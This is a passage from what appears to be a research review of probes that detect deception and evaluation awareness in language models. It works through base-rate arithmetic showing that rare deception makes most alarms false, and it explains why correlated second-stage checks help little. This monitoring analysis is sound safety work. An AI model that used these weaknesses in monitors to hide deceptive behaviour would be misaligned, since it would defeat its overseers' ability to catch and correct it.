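None of the deception or evaluation-awareness studies described here appears to count how often its concept occurs in pretraining data. Their low scores could come from weak directions, unrepresentative examples or differences in format, and there is more direct evidence for the last two. One way to test the effect of frequency would be to fit the same probes to models like those of Tice, Radmard and colleagues, whose pretraining data contained different amounts of text about AI systems behaving badly. This would not isolate frequency, though,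 because the topic of the text would change along with it.

### When the behaviour is rare in use

A probe with a high score can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 95% of deceptive conversations, raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million conversations:

- 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are honest, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

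Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.94%. In general, if the behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

On a test set where half the conversations are deceptive, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be real, compared with about 49% if 1 conversation in 100 were deceptive. Because this share depends on how common deception is, a balanced test set is a poor guide to the share of real alarms in use.

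A probe this good would also outperform most reported probes on new data. If the scores for honest and deceptive conversations follow two bell curves of equal width, detecting 95% of deceptive conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1% requires an AUROC of about 0.998. The table applies the same assumption to two of the lower scores reported above.

| AUROC | Deceptive conversations detected at 1% false alarms | Real alarms if 1 in 10,000 is deceptive |
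|---|---|---|
| 0.661 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 0.881 | 26% | 0.26% |
| 0.998 | 95% | 0.94% |

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real at a 95% detection rate. Small tests cannot confirm a rate that low. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten times too high, would still raise no false alarms in about 37% of tests with 1,000 honest conversations.

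A second check on each flagged conversation can greatly reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so 47% of the alarms are real. However, two probes that respond to the format of a prompt would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help less.
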